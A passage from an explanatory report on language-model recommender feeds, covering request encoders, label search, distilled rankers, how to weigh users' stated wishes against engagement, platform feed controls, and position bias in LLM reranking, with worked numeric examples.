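| D, library reopening | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 − 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B, new bus route | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 − 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A, local crime report | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.9 − 0.7 | 0.2 |
| E, celebrity video | (0.0, 0.3) | 0.0 − 0.3 | −0.3 |
| C, national political quarrel | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 − 0.9 | −0.8 |

The two best posts come first, but the crime report comes third because it is local. "No crime stories" still needs a filter.

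As with any embedding search, the system computes the item embeddings in advance, so each request needs only one encoder run. Each new post also needs one run when it is published. At the price used above, running a model over all 10 million posts once would cost $40, the same as a single request with direct scoring.

Carroll and colleagues estimate that, for 10 million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the encoders are at least 100 million times more efficient than asking a language model about every item. Querying a model that way is impractical for a feed, so ordinary retrieval is a more useful comparison. In their abstract, they describe serving times and costs as on par with those of current recommenders, and results as better than those of simple embedding retrieval.

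This speed reduces accuracy, because the item encoder condenses each film into an embedding before anyone makes a request. The embedding may lose a detail that someone later asks for, such as the dog surviving. A model that reads the request and the description together can check for that detail, so it is still worth using one to rank the short list.

### Why ranks worked better than scores

CTRL-Rec combines the request score with the base score using the formula given earlier, base score + w_control × v. Carroll and colleagues found that adding the raw scores worked worse than ranking all the films separately by each score and combining the ranks. They suspect that the two kinds of score are spread out very differently. An invented example with equal weights shows how this could cause trouble:

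| Film | Base score | Request score | Sum of scores | Base rank | Request rank | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| X | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Z | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Film W has the highest sum of scores, although it fits the request worst, because its base score is far above the others. If ranks are summed instead, X wins with the lowest total. However, ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. They would be the same if X fit the request perfectly and the other three hardly fit at all.

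In the study with real users, w_control was 0.995. The formula as written leaves the base score with a weight of 1, but the researchers describe the method as interpolating between ranks, so the weight left for behavior was presumably 0.005:

combined rank = 0.995 × request rank + 0.005 × base rank

Even at a ratio of 199 to 1 in favor of the request, behavior matters because the catalogue is so large. Among 87,000 films, moving from first to last in the behavior-based ranking adds 435 points to a film's combined rank, as much as moving down about 437 places in the request ranking. A film that ranks 400th for the request and first for behavior has a combined rank of 398, which places it above a film that ranks first for the request and last for behavior, with 436. In effect, the request selects several hundred films, and behavior considerably affects which of them appear at the top.

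With only 100 candidates and the same weight, behavior could offset a gap of at most half a place in the ranking, so it would do little more than break ties. A developer who moves from searching a catalogue to reranking a short list would need to choose a new weight.

### Moving one person's feed toward another's

In the first test, Carroll and colleagues picked random pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make one person's top ten films resemble the other's. They first looked for the best combination of genre and decade filters. Then they also let Gemini 2.5 Flash write requests to CTRL-Rec. The model compared each result with the target and revised its request up to three times. They measured the distance between two lists by comparing their average film embeddings.

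Filters alone removed much of the distance between the feeds in each pair. Adding requests cut the remaining distance by about 30% for pairs whose feeds were already similar and by up to about 45% for more distant pairs. The number of films in common also generally rose, with an exception among the distant pairs.

This shows how much requests can change a feed when the writer knows exactly what the result should be. Gemini wrote the requests with the target list in view, and the researchers kept its best attempt. A person has only a rough idea of the feed they want and gives up sooner.

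### Nineteen film enthusiasts

For the second test, 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, looked for recommendations based on their own ratings. They spent eight minutes with genre and decade filters alone and eight with both the filters and CTRL-Rec. The researchers varied which version came first, so that the order would not favor either one. Participants then rated each version on a scale from 1 to 7:

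| Measure | With CTRL-Rec | Filters only | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.039 |
| Easy to express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.039 |
| Effort required | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.268 |
| Filters were valuable | 4.2 | 6.1 | 0.006 |
| Share of films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | 0.308 |
| Share of films already watched | 5% | 15% | 0.027 |

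A q-value adjusts for the number of comparisons. If researchers accept every result with a q-value of 0.039 or less, about 3.9% of the accepted results should be false positives.

The improvement in expressing preferences is large and convincing. The results for control and satisfaction are weaker, with unadjusted p-values of 0.046, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Participants also knew which version had the new feature, so they may have rated it more generously.

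The similar share of films marked "Interested" is encouraging, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest loss of engagement. Clicking "Interested" is also much easier than watching a film. The drop in films already watched is more informative, since a recommender based on past ratings tends to suggest films its users already know. One participant said CTRL-Rec found unusual films that the filters had missed, and another kept a request vague to allow for surprises.

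CTRL-Rec's results may not carry over to a news feed. MovieLens consists largely of well-known films, which were probably in the language models' training data, whereas a news feed is full of events that were not. The participants were 27 years old on average, and most watched three to five films a month. The training requests and judgments all came from language models, so the encoders learned to predict Llama's judgments of what suits a request and will repeat any errors in them, such as misjudging what people mean by "gentle".

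CTRL-Rec also scores each film separately, so it can't handle requests about the mix of a feed, such as half comedies and half documentaries.

### Labels prepared in advance

A platform can also prepare labels for its posts, such as "crime", "calm" or the name of a town, and turn each request into a search over them. Meta does this on its social network Threads. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, describe how a language model splits a request into things to include and exclude, then matches each one to a fixed vocabulary. For the example request, the resulting search might be:

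TOWN and CALM and not CRIME

The model turns the request into a search over labels once, and the system can rerun that search whenever there are new posts. Unlike a dot product, the search can apply "not CRIME" as a hard constraint, if the labels are right. But like a structured record, it can't represent a preference that has no matching label.

Wang and colleagues tested three versions of the search on real requests, with 20 places to fill per request. When the search used the person's own words, a language model judged an average of 5.58 posts good enough. Having a model rewrite the request raised this to 6.61, and letting the model also choose the labels raised it to 7.73. In a separate check, people agreed with the judge on 84 of 89 posts it had called relevant.

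Threads can also use a language model to rerank the results. In a randomized comparison, reranking lowered the share of irrelevant posts from 4.8% to 2.8% and raised the share of clearly relevant ones from 65.6% to 67.8%. But the reranked path is slower and more expensive, so it supplied only 3,770 posts, compared with 50,922 without reranking. Some of the improvement may come from being more selective, since the difference in irrelevant posts almost disappeared when the researchers compared posts shown in the same session.

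### Fetching and storing candidates

People usually reopen a feed many times after making a request, so a system can save work by storing earlier results. Scores are easy to reuse when the model scores each candidate separately. If someone opens an app ten times a day and sees a list of 100 candidates each time, with 30 new ones in each list after the first, storing the scores cuts daily model calls from 1,000 to 370.

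*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that stores candidates instead. When someone expresses a new interest, the system searches for suitable posts in the background and saves the best ones, so the search doesn't delay the feed. The next time the feed loads, the system mixes some of the saved posts with the usual candidates, and a small language model scores the whole list.

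Scoring takes 323 milliseconds, but it runs alongside other parts of the recommender. Xu and colleagues report that the system therefore adds only 0.043% to the delay on the critical path, the steps that determine how long the person waits. In a live test lasting several months, people dismissed 1.7% fewer posts and disliked 2.7% fewer. Participants could give feedback only through buttons with suggested reasons, so the test doesn't show how well the system handles typed requests. The buttons alone produced no such improvement, which suggests that the retrieval and ranking caused the reductions.

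Stored candidates go out of date, and there are none for an interest that someone has only just added. Instagram's CLEAR therefore searches immediately when an interest is new or its stored videos are stale. It also stores information that many users can share, such as whether a phrase is sensitive. Thousands of people may have "watercolor painting" in their profiles, but the system has to check the phrase only once. Guo and colleagues report that this removed about 98% of sensitivity checks. The system keeps each person's history and preferences separate.

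### Smaller models for the final ranking

A smaller language model can rank the short list after being trained to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. RecBot also uses distilled models. *GenRec* (2026) explains that the computation needed to run Netflix's recommender is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the length of its input, so Netflix tries to reduce both. The model also ranks all the candidates in one pass instead of writing out a list.

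Several recent results suggest that the savings can be large:

- *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) reports that a model with 1.2 billion parameters took 9.2 milliseconds per query, against 27 for the larger model that trained it, and scored better on the validation data.
- *DecisionRank* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that ranked 100 search results more accurately than DirectRank, a competing reranker, and ran 17 to 25 times faster.
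- *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) found that a distilled shopping model with 0.6 billion parameters matched an untuned one with 4 billion on one set of tests, at 2.8 times the speed.

In the shopping study, large general-purpose models were more than eight percentage points more accurate than the best small model, but they took 3.4 to 11.8 seconds per call, which is too slow for quick responses.

Training a model for the exact task matters more than its size. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match posts to stated preferences, and it had an F1 score of 0.75 on 1,029 examples labeled by people. Without this training, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.61 and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.39. Most of the training labels came from larger models, supplemented by users' reactions.

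A small model may lose its advantage outside the task it was trained for. CLEAR uses a model with 3 billion parameters to describe people's interests. Its top ten interests were slightly better than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate comparison, Gemini cost about 216 times as much to run. But when Guo and colleagues compared complete profiles, Gemini's F1 score was 0.71 against CLEAR's 0.55. A reranker trained on requests about topics could similarly fail on requests about tone.

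*DuoLM* (2026) is a compromise between encoders and full reading. One language model condenses each item into a single embedding in advance. When someone requests recommendations, a second model takes these embeddings as input in place of the full text, along with the person's past feedback. It can still process the candidate and the history together, but its input is much shorter.

### Searching with a personal agent

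The Amazon system described earlier, which keeps a weighted list of interests on the person's device, searches with embeddings much as CTRL-Rec does. Li and colleagues score each post by the weighted average of its similarities to all the interests. This ranks posts in the same order as combining the interests into one embedding and comparing each post with that, so a whole profile needs only one search.

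To train the shared embeddings, the researchers had a language model read articles and suggest interests that might lead someone to each one. Training then moved the embeddings of matching articles and interests closer together and pushed others apart. With ordinary embeddings, the profiles scored about 55% at ranking clicked articles above unclicked ones, barely better than chance. Training raised the score to 77%. When the researchers added a new interest to a profile, matching articles appeared in 88% of cases.

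Öncel and colleagues also found that replacing their encoder with a small language model of similar size improved ranking accuracy by 14% on songs and 8% on fashion, but only 1% on films. Their largest catalogue had about 31,000 items, so the test doesn't show how the method performs on millions.

Combining interests into one embedding can favor items that moderately match every interest. Suppose a person gives jazz and gardening equal weight. A jazz album with a similarity of 0.9 to jazz and 0.1 to gardening scores 0.5, so it ranks below a playlist for gardeners with a similarity of 0.6 to both, which scores 0.6. Searching for each interest separately, as CLEAR does, avoids this but takes more searches, and the system must decide how many items to take from each.

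Because the Amazon profiles can't record dislikes, Li and colleagues suggest the agent could remove unwanted items after retrieval, but they didn't test this. For "No crime stories", the agent could fetch 100 articles and ask a small model whether each one is a crime story. At Perplexity's price, that would cost about $0.0004 for short articles. The agent should fetch more articles than it needs, since a search for town news may return a page of crime reports.

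## Weighing stated wishes against past behaviour

A system that scores items against a user's request also needs a rule for how much that score should count. Suppose someone asks for no crime stories, then opens three of them the same evening. Ranking by clicks alone would give the request no effect, but ranking by the request alone would ignore good evidence about what holds the person's attention. The weight w_control (w for short) sets the balance between the two in the formula that adds a request score to the base score.

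### The case for words and the case for behaviour

Ranking by clicks and viewing time favours whatever catches people's attention, including posts they wish they had skipped. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, cite two versions of this argument. Agan and colleagues suggest that bias affects people more when they act quickly, so a system that learns from habits such as lingering over a post will reproduce the bias. Brady and colleagues suggest that moral and emotional posts, and posts about people's own group, naturally draw attention, which ranking for attention exploits. Someone writing a request has more time to think and no tempting post in front of them.

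One objection is that people may click on angry posts because they want them. After all, they chose which accounts to follow. Many earlier studies couldn't rule this out. For example, researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommender led people to extreme channels, but later studies found that people often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

One argument for relying on behaviour is that there is much more data on it. According to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons to posts in 2022 and has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". Meta reported that the buttons produced a few orders of magnitude less data than ordinary interactions, and that some people never used them. Someone might press one of the buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day.

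Behaviour can also correct an idealized request. People may ask for long documentaries because they wish they were someone who watches them. If they scroll past every documentary for a month, the request probably needs revising, though a single evening is weak evidence. Preferences also change, and people seldom update their settings when they do. Meta noticed that some people like a post and then ask to see less of the same, perhaps because they have had enough. Both signals may be accurate, and in that case the later one should count for more.

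### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues designed an experiment to separate people's deliberate choices from the effects of ranking. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking, which predicted engagement, would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This list reflects people's choice of accounts but not the ranking.

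Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, usually about twenty, in random order. They said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table compares the engagement ranking with the newest-first list in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. Researchers often call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

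| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

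All of these effects are statistically significant, but they only partly support relying on stated wishes. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, so behaviour was not a bad guide overall. However, the political tweets it chose were much angrier than those in the newest-first list (+0.75), and people wanted them less. Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service, so time spent is a poor measure of whether people want the political posts they see.

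Using the same value of w for every subject may therefore be too simple, because a request about political news has more to correct than one about cooking.

### A timeline built from people's answers

The researchers also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility.

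However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell mainly because the timeline contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulated timeline and the engagement ranking did not differ significantly in their effect on people's opinions of either side. Following people's political wishes could thus produce a calmer but more one-sided feed.

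Asking people to reflect doesn't stop them favouring their own political side, but this may be specific to politics. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by deliberate choice, which would explain why they still do so after reflection.

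The researchers avoided the problem with a small change to how the simulation broke ties. With twenty tweets and only three possible scores, at least seven tweets must share a score, so the tie-breaking rule strongly affects the ranking. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward a political side greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side. But a platform that adopted this rule would be adding the researchers' preference, which its users had not stated.

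The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. People might welcome polite tweets from the other side, but the pool may have contained very few. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

The experiment is closer to a best case for typed requests. Participants judged tweets they had just read, so they didn't have to foresee what might bother them, and the simulation used their actual answers, which a real system would have to predict. The experiment also doesn't show that a different ranking would change anyone's politics. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months.

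### What platforms have learned

Platform staff rarely publish their internal tests, but some have pooled their experience. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop where 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute spent eight hours refining 20 propositions about how signals other than engagement affect ranking. They conclude that such signals have much unrealized potential and can improve outcomes for both platforms and society. The obstacles they describe are technical and common to many platforms, and include too little or poor-quality data and complex trade-offs. Expert consensus is weaker evidence than an experiment, although many of these experts had worked on ranking themselves.

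One way around the shortage of data is to use what people say they want to decide which behaviour should count. Milli and colleagues describe their earlier method, which uses passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts people's stated wishes. For example, if people who linger over crime reports usually say they don't want more of them, the system should give that lingering little weight, even for someone who has never written a request. Agarwal and colleagues use the timing of people's return visits to a service, on the theory that a return visit reflects a more considered judgement than a click.

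Both methods change the base score, so they could help the many people who never type anything. The first needs stated preferences, which a platform can get from surveys. Social Media Today reported that Meta has used surveys to improve recommendations in Reels.

### Ranking by chosen values

People may care less about a post's subject than about what it offers them. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) collected 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness, from research on social media and built a language-model classifier for each. Their browser extension reorders a person's X feed in real time according to the values they choose. Based on interviews and other qualitative work with 12 people and a quantitative study of 257, they concluded that people's needs differ too much for a small set of values to serve everyone.

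In other studies, the researchers chose the values. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), for example, describes how Jia and colleagues reordered feeds to reduce anti-democratic attitudes and hostility between parties. The technique is much the same, but a platform that uses it this way is pursuing a social goal that some of its users may not share.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system in which people set weights for basic human values. For this to work, people have to understand what each value means, the language model has to detect it in posts, and the final order has to reflect the weights. The paper argues for testing such systems on people's own feeds, because the mix of values varies from feed to feed and people may miss the subtext of posts they wouldn't normally see.

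Giving each part of a request its own weight can decide rankings that a single request score leaves open. In the example of calm town news, neither the political quarrel nor the celebrity video is local, and the quarrel has the higher base score, 0.70 against 0.60. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier rates the quarrel 0.1 for calm and the video 0.7. The video then ranks higher if the weight on calm is more than about 0.17, which is the 0.10 gap in base scores divided by the 0.60 gap in calm ratings. Someone who cares only about local news could set that weight to zero and keep the quarrel ahead.

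### One request at different weights

The full example shows how much depends on w. The request is still "Calm news about my town. No crime stories." The request scores are the ones a language model might give without a filter: 0.05 for the crime report (A), 0.90 for the bus route (B), 0.20 for the political quarrel (C), 0.95 for the library reopening (D) and 0.10 for the celebrity video (E). The formula is

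score = base score + w × request score

| w | A | B | C | D | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 | A, C, E, B, D |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.64 | A, C, B, E, D |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.70 | B, D, C, A, E |
| 5 | 1.05 | 4.85 | 1.70 | 5.00 | 1.10 | D, B, C, E, A |

At w = 0.4 the bus route has moved up one place, but the crime report still leads. A post that fits the request better overtakes another when

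w > difference in base scores / difference in request scores

B passes A when w is more than 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53, and D passes A when w is more than 0.55 / 0.90, or about 0.61. At w = 1, both local posts are at the top, as the person wanted, but the crime report is fourth, ahead of a harmless video. The crime report drops to last place only when w is more than 4, and even then it stays in the feed.

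Setting the weight that high to enforce a ban causes other problems. At w = 5, the library moves above the bus route because the model scored it 0.05 higher, a difference that may mean nothing. The person's behaviour favoured the bus route but no longer affects the order. Small variations in the model's scores would decide every close ranking in the same way.

No fixed weight works for every post either. Suppose a shocking local crime attracts so much interest that a report about it has a base score of 1.30. With a request score of 0.05, the report would total 1.35 at w = 1 and rank first. A negative request score would push crime stories down but, like RecBot's penalty, would not keep them out of a feed that was short of other posts.

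A prohibition therefore needs a filter rather than a weight. Once a filter has removed A, a moderate w is enough to account for the soft preference. At w = 0.65 the order is B, D, C, E. The two local posts come first, and their order still depends on past behaviour.

A platform shouldn't treat a mild dislike as a ban. If a user asks for "less crime", the platform can give crime stories a negative request score and add it to their other scores. It shouldn't handle a request for "no crime" this way.

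### What people can ask for

By late 2026 several large platforms accepted some kind of written request. The last column of the table estimates how each control would handle the example request, based on published descriptions.

| Control | What people enter | The example request |
|---|---|---|
| Threads, Dear Algo | A public post asking for more or less of something | Everyone could see it, and it would lapse after three days |
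| Threads, Your Algo | A private request about topics | It would lapse after a week at most |
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Topics to see more or less of | "Calm" is a mood, which the June 2026 version did not support |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Wishes in their own words | The person could type all of it, but might still see crime stories |
| TikTok, Manage Topics | Sliders for set topics, and words to filter | A filter could catch "crime", but the sliders don't cover moods |

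Threads introduced Dear Algo in February 2026. People write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want, and their feed changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed. The three-day limit makes sense for the examples in the announcement, which are temporary wishes, such as more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a television series the person hasn't caught up on.

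Many wishes are too personal for a public post, including those that reveal where someone lives or what upsets them. In June Threads added Your Algo, which keeps requests private and lets people make them last one, three or seven days. Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) announced the feature for the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Someone with a standing rule such as "never show me war films" would have to renew it at least once a week.

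Instagram first tested its editable list of interests on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026). Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked for "posts from people I follow", the tool returned "no results found".

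It is odd for a control over recommendations not to allow this wish, since following an account is one of the clearest ways to state a preference. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, told users that recommendations had filled a gap after people moved their personal moments to stories and private messages. In a passage from the same post, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, he also argued that the major apps would be far less important without recommendations. That may be true of Instagram, but on Twitter in 2023, people wanted the newest tweets from accounts they followed almost as much as the tweets the algorithm chose.

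Instagram does let people express the wish in other ways. They can open a separate Following feed without recommendations, or mark accounts as favourites to give their posts priority in the main feed, as Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* explains. Mosseri said in June that the company was working on requests about people, moods and types of content.

Facebook's version, from October 2026, goes furthest in accepting ordinary language. Hutchinson reported that after someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it, and they can answer in their own words. Meta's *User Control* also lists an option for firm exclusions, which hides posts that contain chosen words or emojis.

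TikTok relies more on fixed categories. Its 2024 Manage Topics tool has sliders for subjects such as sports, travel, humour and current events. In 2025 the company added filters that use AI to catch the word a person enters along with its synonyms and related words. *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian overview of these tools published in June, describes both. Turning down "current events" would presumably reduce news about bus routes as well as news about crime, so the person in the example would do better with the filter.

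The same overview lists no comparable tool from YouTube or X. The Next Web's *Threads hits 500 million users* noted in June that X had nothing like Your Algo. X users can mute words, and YouTube users can use outside tools such as Compass, the browser extension for Shorts.

### Who sets the weight

On all of these services, the platform decides how much a request counts. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* noted that Meta's announcement of Dear Algo didn't explain how the system weighs requests against other signals, or what it does when two requests conflict. Meta's engineers have since published more about how Threads and Instagram find and rank posts for requests, including tests of each part, but users can't see how much their requests count in their own feeds.

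Speed is a poor substitute for this information. Facebook says that recommendations adapt within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). But in the example, a system with w = 0.32 could respond instantly and still only move the bus route above the celebrity video.

Labels on individual posts are more useful. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that posts shown because of a Dear Algo request would be labelled as such, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. A person who sees several of these labels knows that the request is having some effect. But labels can't show how many posts a request to see less of something has removed, and those are the requests that people most need to check.

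Hayes also said that requests take effect only after approval, ideally within minutes, and that engaging with many of the resulting posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing them. When a request expires after three days, its weight in effect drops to zero, and only what the system has learned from behaviour remains. This favours requests for more of something. Someone who asks for local news and reads it will have raised the base scores of local posts by the time the request ends. But someone who asks for fewer crime reports will have had fewer chances to ignore them, and their old clicks still count, so the reports may well come back.

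Platforms also have a financial interest in how they weigh stated wishes against past behaviour. The longer people stay in an app, the more advertisements they see, as Social Media Today noted in an article on why Instagram doesn't make the Following feed its default. Mosseri argues that giving people more control is good for the business too, and the small rise in sales in RecBot's live test offers some support.

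The usual A/B tests are a poor way to choose w, because most people never write a request. If 2% of users write one and a higher weight makes them spend 5% less time in the app, average time across all users falls by only 0.1%, which a test could easily miss. It could just as easily miss a large gain in satisfaction. It would be better to compare weights only among people who have made requests, and to ask them whether they got what they wanted.

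A system could also let people set the weight themselves, much as Bonsai does. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a newer Bluesky feed that lets people inspect and change the ranking. Most people won't know what a weight of 0.4 means, so a slider should come with a live preview of the feed. In the example, every setting from 0 to 0.31 gives the same five posts in the same order, so anyone who moved an unlabelled slider within that range would reasonably think it was broken.

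## Testing whether the ranking is stable

A language model may rank the same posts differently when the prompt lists them in a different order. Someone who edits a request and gets a different feed could therefore mistake the effect of the order for the effect of the edit. Before judging what a request does, a developer needs to measure how much the ranking varies when nothing relevant has changed.

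| What changes | Example | Should the ranking move? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of candidates in the prompt | The library reopening comes first instead of fourth | No |
| Wording of the request | "No crime stories" becomes "Leave out crime news" | No |
| Random sampling | The same prompt runs twice | No |
| The model | The provider releases a new version | Only where the new version understands the request better |
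| What the person wants | "Crime is fine if it is about my street" | Yes |

In a live feed, several of these changes happen together, so a test has to change one thing at a time. Between two visits, new posts arrive and alter the order of the posts in the prompt, and the provider may also have updated the model.

### How much the order matters

In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave each model a person's history and a list of candidate films or books, and had it rank the list 20 times, shuffling the candidates each time. They took the rankings from the models' probabilities, so the same prompt always produced the same ranking. Any difference between a model's rankings of the same candidates therefore came from the order of the list.

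They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of items:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. On lists of 25 films, Qwen averaged 0.58. Such a list has 300 pairs, so the rankings from two shuffles typically agreed on 237 pairs and disagreed on 63. About one pair in five therefore depended on the order in which the program listed the films. Across the three models and both datasets, the average tau for lists of 25 ranged from 0.58 to 0.70.

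Tau doesn't show which preferences are unstable, so the researchers also counted how often a model ranked item i above item j:

q(i, j) = number of rankings with i above j / number of rankings

If the library reopening (D) ranks above the bus route (B) in 14 of 20 shuffles, q(D, B) is 0.7. Two further measures use these counts.

Pairwise instability measures how much a preference depends on where the two items appear in the prompt. The researchers divide the prompt into regions, such as beginning, middle and end, and calculate q separately for each combination of regions. A pair's instability is the highest q minus the lowest. For example, if the highest is 90%, when D is near the beginning and B near the end, and the lowest is 40%, when they swap places, the instability is 0.5. The average over all pairs was between 0.39 and 0.54, depending on the model and dataset. These figures probably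 overstate the problem. Three regions make nine combinations, so 20 shuffles give only about two rankings for each, and the highest and lowest values will be far apart partly by chance. The measure is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute figure.

Global inconsistency measures how well one ranking can represent all 20. The best compromise is the ranking that contradicts the fewest observed preferences, and global inconsistency is the share it contradicts. Suppose q(D, B) is 0.7, q(B, C) is 0.8 and q(D, C) is 0.9, where C is the political quarrel. The best compromise is D, B, C. It contradicts 30%, 20% and 10% of the rankings on the three pairs, so the inconsistency is the average, 0.2. For Qwen on films it was 0.14, so the ranking from a typical shuffle disagreed with the best compromise on about 41 of the 300 pairs.

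The third measure, output agreement, is simply the average tau between the 20 rankings.

### The best hit rate came with the worst agreement

Bito and colleagues compared the plain prompt with three remedies. The table shows Qwen's results for 25 films. The hit rate is the share of lists in which the top five included at least one film the person later rated. The last column is calculated from tau.

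| Method | Passes through the model | Hit rate | Tau | Pairs that differ, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 0.534 | 0.58 | 63 |
| Average of three shuffles | 3 | 0.545 | 0.72 | 42 |
| Picking one item at a time | 25 | 0.537 | 0.76 | 35 |
| STELLA | Up to 10, plus calibration | 0.553 | 0.12 | 132 |

STELLA measures in advance how each position in the prompt affects a model's choices, then corrects for it. For all three models on both datasets, it had the best hit rate but also the lowest agreement between rankings, with tau always below 0.13. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 150 pairs, so a difference of 132 pairs is close to random.

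Both results are possible because the hit rate counts a success whenever any suitable item reaches the top five, and different shuffles can put different suitable items there. The models were also not very accurate. Every list contained at least one suitable item, so a random order would have a hit rate of at least 0.20, and on Amazon Books all the methods scored between 0.21 and 0.26. A model that can barely tell which books suit a person has little basis for ranking them consistently. A good hit rate is therefore no evidence of stability, although a better model might improve both accuracy and stability.

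STELLA also reduced the average effect of position. With 25 films and five top places, films in each position of the prompt would reach the top five 20% of the time if position had no effect. In the Llama test on films, the plain prompt favoured films listed later, while STELLA came closer to an even spread. An even spread doesn't show that the ranking is stable, because choosing films at random would also produce one. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) describes a related correction that estimates the bias by running the prompt with empty passages. It improved accuracy by more than 10 points out of 100 where the bias was strong, but a developer who uses it should still measure agreement between shuffles.

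The direction of the bias varies too. Qiao and colleagues found that models trained to rank passages did worse when the relevant passage came late in the prompt. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) found that a fine-tuned Llama model favoured positions somewhat before the middle. Listing the most promising candidates first may therefore help with one model and hurt with another.

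### Averaging, or picking one item at a time

To average rankings, the program shuffles the list three times, prompts the model to rank each version, gives each item points for its place in each ranking, and sorts the items by their totals. This triples the cost but adds little delay, because the three prompts can run at the same time.

To rank items one at a time, the model chooses the best one, the program removes it and shuffles the rest, and the model chooses again. These passes can't run in parallel because each depends on the previous choice. Lyu and Xia measured 0.14 seconds for Decisions with 20 books. At that speed, 25 passes would take about 3.5 seconds. A feed that shows only ten posts could stop after ten passes, or 1.4 seconds.

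An earlier study by the same team, *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025), used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the average tau between shuffles for films:

| Method | 10 films | 20 films | 30 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Average of three shuffles | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Picking one film at a time | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

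Picking one item at a time helps more as the list gets longer. It also made the rankings more accurate for films but less accurate for books. Picking five films at a time from a list of 20 takes only four passes, but tau was 0.67, lower than the tau from averaging three shuffles, so averaging is the better use of three or four passes. The model in this study wrote out its rankings, so some of the variation may come from random sampling rather than the order of the list.

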